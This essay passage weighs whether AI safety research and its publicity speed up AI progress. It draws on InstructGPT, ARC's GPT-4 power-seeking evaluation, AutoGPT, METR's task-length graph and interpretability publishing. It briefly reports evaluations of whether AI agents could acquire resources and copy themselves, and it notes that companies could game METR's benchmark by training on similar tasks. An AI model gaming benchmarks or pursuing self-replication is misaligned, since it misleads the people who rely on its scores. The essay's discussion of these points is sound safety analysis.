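The safety researcher Dan Hendrycks had argued in the same discussion that OpenAI's alignment team did serious harm with InstructGPT. He said the team's work made ChatGPT arrive "far earlier", which brought many billions of dollars into AGI projects. Christiano thought Hendrycks was blaming the wrong step. He suggested objecting when a lab deliberately generates hype for its own advantage, but not when safety research makes products more useful. He held up Anthropic as a model of good behaviour because it had kept its own chatbot for research.

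Safety researchers would have to give up a lot of work if they avoided everything that makes AI more useful. Both companies and people who worry about safety want models that are reliable and don't confidently say false things. Christiano thinks dropping such work would delay AI only slightly.

His proposal treats doing research and publicising it as separate decisions. They were separate for ChatGPT, where the research was finished months before the excitement started. Altman said in the interview that developers had been able to use the model behind ChatGPT for about ten months before OpenAI released the chatbot, and that he had expected one of them to build something like it. A commenter pointed out, though, that OpenAI had long banned most of the interesting uses of chatbots.

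In a busy field, the technical side effects of safety research count for little after the counterfactual discount, and a team that abandons the research loses all of its safety benefit. The publicity may count for more, but a team can often avoid it by posting a paper without a launch event or a social media campaign. Christiano's estimates are consistent with this. He estimated that the release of ChatGPT caused one to four weeks of acceleration, not far short of the five weeks that a tenth of all researchers might cause over ten years.

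But a lab can't always do safety research without attracting attention. If a safety team stops a model from making things up, the company will probably have a better product to sell, which may become famous even if nobody promotes the research behind it. The lab's intentions don't matter much either, because investors spend just as much when the hype is accidental. Christiano said it wasn't obvious that OpenAI had meant to create hype, only that it didn't seem to have worried about the possibility.

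Publicity and ideas are hardest to separate for evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, often of whether it can do something dangerous. An evaluation helps only if someone who can act on the result hears about it.

### GPT-4's system card and AutoGPT

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, began as a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In early 2023 OpenAI gave ARC access to GPT-4 before its release so the team could look for signs of power-seeking. OpenAI described this work in GPT-4's system card, a 60-page document about the model's risks. METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023) gave more information three days later.

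To find out whether a model could be dangerous on its own, evaluators have to give it some independence. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four simple agents for METR by connecting language models to tools, and tested whether the agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to unfamiliar problems. Software companies also want agents that can work by themselves, though for different reasons.

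On 30 March 2023, sixteen days after GPT-4 came out, the game designer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT. According to IBM's *What is AutoGPT?*, the program breaks a user's goal into smaller tasks and has models such as GPT-4 carry them out, so the user doesn't have to prompt every step.

A forum commenter suggested that ARC's evaluation may have inspired AutoGPT, whose creators had read about it in the system card. But many people were already building similar things, such as LangChain, which connects language models to other software. The commenter therefore thought the evaluation had probably made a few weeks' difference at most, while its benefits seemed quite strong.

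The sixteen-day gap is weak evidence, since anyone who wanted to build an agent with GPT-4 had to wait for GPT-4. *On AutoGPT* offers better evidence. It describes a venture capitalist who also had the idea of turning GPT-4 into an agent and got GPT-4 to write the code. If someone who wasn't a programmer could do this, plenty of other people could have done it soon. We would still need to know whether the venture capitalist had seen AutoGPT or the system card first.

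Three weeks out of 36 months gives a retained weight of about 0.02. The date of AGI would move by less than three weeks. The commenter didn't say whether the few weeks were a delay to agent programs or to AGI, but the point about LangChain is evidence only about agent programs.

This example is mostly about an idea, but it also shows that an evaluator may not control the publicity. ARC's team ran the tests, and OpenAI published the system card.

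### Whether METR's graph speeds up AI

METR's later work drew much more attention. It measures how long tasks take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. When METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, appeared on the podcast episode *The most important graph in AI right now*, the best models had reached one hour, up from about 30 minutes seven months earlier and 15 minutes seven months before that. By May 2026 METR had put one model at 16 hours or more and said its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer.

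The METR graph has had a large audience. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* cites Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who called the graph "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI would be a big deal. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* complains that in 2025 the whole discussion of AI depended on 14 test tasks, the only ones METR had in the one-to-four-hour range.

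In a more recent forum discussion, a commenter said that Barnes was underestimating how much METR contributes to acceleration. The commenter was replying to someone who thought that safety people no longer sped up AI as much as they used to. That person agreed that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had probably brought AGI closer, because few people took the subject seriously in 2008, so he accounted for a large share of the discussion, and his audience included many people talented enough to work on AGI. But they thought AGI was now "in the water supply", so one more person hearing about it made much less difference.

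METR's critic pointed out that people from the safety community had helped create OpenAI and Anthropic, and that any estimate of the community's side effects should include this. Christiano's figure of less than 1 per cent covers less, because he excluded GPT-3 as deliberate. The critic also distinguished people who think for themselves about advanced AI from people who talk about AGI because it has become respectable. In the critic's view, the first group speeds things up by working out what should come next, and it is still small.

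The water-supply argument could mean that attention brings in fewer people than it used to. If a talk in 2008 persuaded ten listeners to work on AGI and the same talk today persuades one, because the others have already decided, the gross effect has fallen by nine-tenths before any counterfactual discount. The argument could also, or instead, mean that the one remaining listener would soon have heard the same thing from someone else, which raises the make-up share.

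Wang's remark is some evidence against the first version, at least for the graph. If many people first learned from the graph that AI would matter, then many people still didn't know this in 2025. But the second version may be right about these people, because new releases were making headlines every few months and most of them would probably have learned the same thing from something else. Suppose nine in ten of those who changed their plans because of the graph would have done so after the next big AI story, an average of four months later. The graph's retained weight is then about 0.2. If the figure is only three in ten, the weight is 0.73.

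Specialists may have needed the graph least. One of the people behind *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid AI progress, said on the forum that the team had formed its views and mostly finished writing before METR published the graph. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, later called the benchmark the best available for predicting very capable AI. The graph therefore gave these forecasters a better way to argue for what they already believed. This may have helped them convince other people, but that is a smaller change than METR's critic seems to have in mind.

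The graph may also affect what AI companies work on. A company that wants a good score has a reason to train its models for long software tasks. This would shift effort within AI and might make that effort more productive. But *How to game the METR plot* points out that the topics of METR's tasks are public. A company could train on similar tasks and raise its score much more than its model's general ability. The score would then be misleading, and the training would have little effect on how soon AGI arrives.

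METR's critic didn't estimate the size of the effect or explain how it came about. This makes it hard to say whether Barnes made a mistake and, if so, how large it is.

### Who hears about interpretability

In the debate about publishing interpretability research, the researcher James Payor objected to making the field prestigious quickly, because capabilities researchers would give the most prestige to whatever helped them most. He called this drinking from a "poisoned well". He admired Anthropic's work on the inner circuits of Transformers but expected that publishing it had been quite harmful. He argued that "indiscriminate hype" does more harm than good, because capabilities research has more people and money behind it and improving a model seems easier than understanding it.

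Another commenter was surprised that he saw so little benefit, since excellent work of this kind could draw many researchers into interpretability. Nanda also wants a large field, including academics who are excited about capabilities, and thinks "do no harm" is an unrealistically high standard. Payor suggested recruiting through invitation-only workshops.

A workshop gives researchers more control than general publicity does over whose attention they attract. Suppose a viral thread leads 20 people to take up interpretability and 40 to look for better architectures, while a workshop leads 10 people into interpretability and 1 into architectures. The thread does twice as much good and forty times as much harm. It is better than the workshop only if one new safety researcher does more than about four times as much good as one new capabilities researcher does harm. These numbers are invented,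 but a team could collect real ones by asking newcomers how they heard about the field and what they went on to do.

The workshop works less well if interpretability needs a lot of ordinary users. The forum writer 1a3orn argued that interpretability tools might improve like other software, through thousands of people using them, complaining and fixing small things. 1a3orn would prefer a future in which most developers can easily look inside their models, even if such tools advanced AI capabilities by six months. One reply was that people may build an AGI out of parts they understand and still not understand the AGI. But if 1a3orn is right, the benefit depends on reaching almost everyone, so a team can't get it by telling a few trusted colleagues.

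Nanda and another researcher, Stephen Casper, would often make the decision earlier, because they think it may be better to work on something else if research is too risky to publish. This is simpler than finding a safe way to publicise the research, but a team often can't tell how risky a result will be before getting it.

### Would this condemn all talk of AI risk?

Hendrycks objects to counting attention at all because he thinks the argument for it proves too much. It would also count against any discussion of the risk of human extinction, since that could draw attention to AI, attract more investment and so bring the danger closer. He accepts that this may be true, but says it isn't a good reason to give up on safety or to let only a few people know about it.

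A rule against ever drawing attention to AI would also forbid warning people about it, and most people who worry about AI would reject that. But we can count the harm from attention without forbidding anything that causes it. A warning could bring AGI two hours closer and still be well worth giving. All discussion of AI causes some of this harm, so to judge a particular paper we have to estimate how much it causes.

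Christiano's way of comparing projects in the same discussion shows the difference:

value = safety progress − X × acceleration

He preferred a project with 10 units of safety progress and 1 of acceleration to one with 1 unit of safety progress and no acceleration. If we think a unit of acceleration is X times as bad as a unit of safety progress is good, the first project is worth 10 − X and the second is worth 1, so the first is better as long as X is less than 9. A ban on acceleration would rule out the first project however small X was.

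Hendrycks proposes that safety researchers aim for as little effect as possible on general capabilities. In computer vision, for example, they can measure this by checking whether a safety method also improves accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. But a paper can leave every such score unchanged and still start a race between companies. Hendrycks blamed InstructGPT for the billions that followed ChatGPT, and much of that money came because people had noticed a chatbot. Since he counts the attention a product attracts, it would be consistent to count the attention warnings attract too, even if there is usually much less of it.

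He has a better argument for preferring a simple rule to a calculation. He worries that researchers have strong incentives to make models more capable and will rationalize whatever they wanted to do. Estimates of attention are easy to bias, because nobody can measure the make-up share and a team that wants publicity can always assume a high one.

But rules have the same problem. In the discussion where AutoGPT came up, Nate Soares, another safety researcher, asked people to stop pushing the frontier of capabilities on purpose. He made an exception for people doing alignment work who sometimes, "mournfully", push it as a side effect. A commenter, M. Y. Zuo, replied that every reader would think the exception applied to them. It may help if a team writes down its estimate before it knows how much attention the paper will get, and asks someone with no stake in the paper to check the estimate.

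### The same rule for benefits

Publicity can also bring regulation, money and researchers to AI safety. If we give publicity full weight when it speeds up AI, we have to give it full weight when it has these effects too. Habryka complained that people discounted the harms of RLHF but not its benefits, and it is just as easy to do the same with publicity. For example, a safety organisation might tell its funders that nobody else could have convinced politicians, but tell its critics that AI companies would have got excited anyway.

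The harms and benefits of publicity often start with the same belief. A commenter on *Sam Altman and Ezra Klein on the AI Revolution*, a forum post about a podcast interview, found some of Altman's remarks disconcerting but still thought the episode was good for safety, because people who came to expect extremely powerful AI within a decade would be easier to convince that it could be dangerous. Those people would also be easier to convince that AI was a good investment, and the commenter had no evidence about how many would respond in each way.

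A release that draws more people into capabilities than into safety could still increase the safety field by a larger proportion, because far fewer people work on safety. If it brought 100 people into a capabilities field of 50,000 and 20 into a safety field of 1,000, capabilities would grow by 0.2 per cent and safety by 2 per cent. The person who made the water-supply argument reasoned similarly, and guessed that Yudkowsky had done more good by building up the safety field than harm by speeding up AI. Whether that guess is right depends on how much the new safety researchers achieve, which is harder to measure than their number.

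The commenter who brought up AutoGPT imagined a project that speeds up AI a little but has a 20 per cent chance of giving regulators clear evidence of danger, so that they slow AI down. If the project's gross effect is to bring AGI two weeks closer, the regulation would have to delay AGI by more than ten weeks to outweigh this on average. If later events would have produced half of each effect anyway, the threshold is still ten weeks, because the discount halves both effects.

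So for publicity that both speeds up AI and helps safety, the discount affects whether the publicity is good or bad overall only if the harm and the benefit deserve different discounts. If we halve only the benefit, because another group would probably have given regulators the same evidence, the delay has to be more than 20 weeks for the publicity to be good overall. If we halve only the harm, because another release would have excited investors anyway, five weeks is enough.

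Evidence that arrives just before a parliament votes may be very hard to replace, while investors get new chances all the time. But a frightening AI incident a few months later might persuade regulators much more effectively than any evaluation. Anyone estimating these effects should therefore identify the likely replacement for each one instead of using a single weight for all publicity.

We also shouldn't count benefits that people only think they are getting. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR as saying that some people had mistaken it for an auditor. METR called its early work on GPT-4 and Claude "informal pilots" and said nobody should think it had audited either model. If a regulator heard about those tests and concluded that someone was already checking the models, the publicity made AI no safer and may have delayed a real audit.
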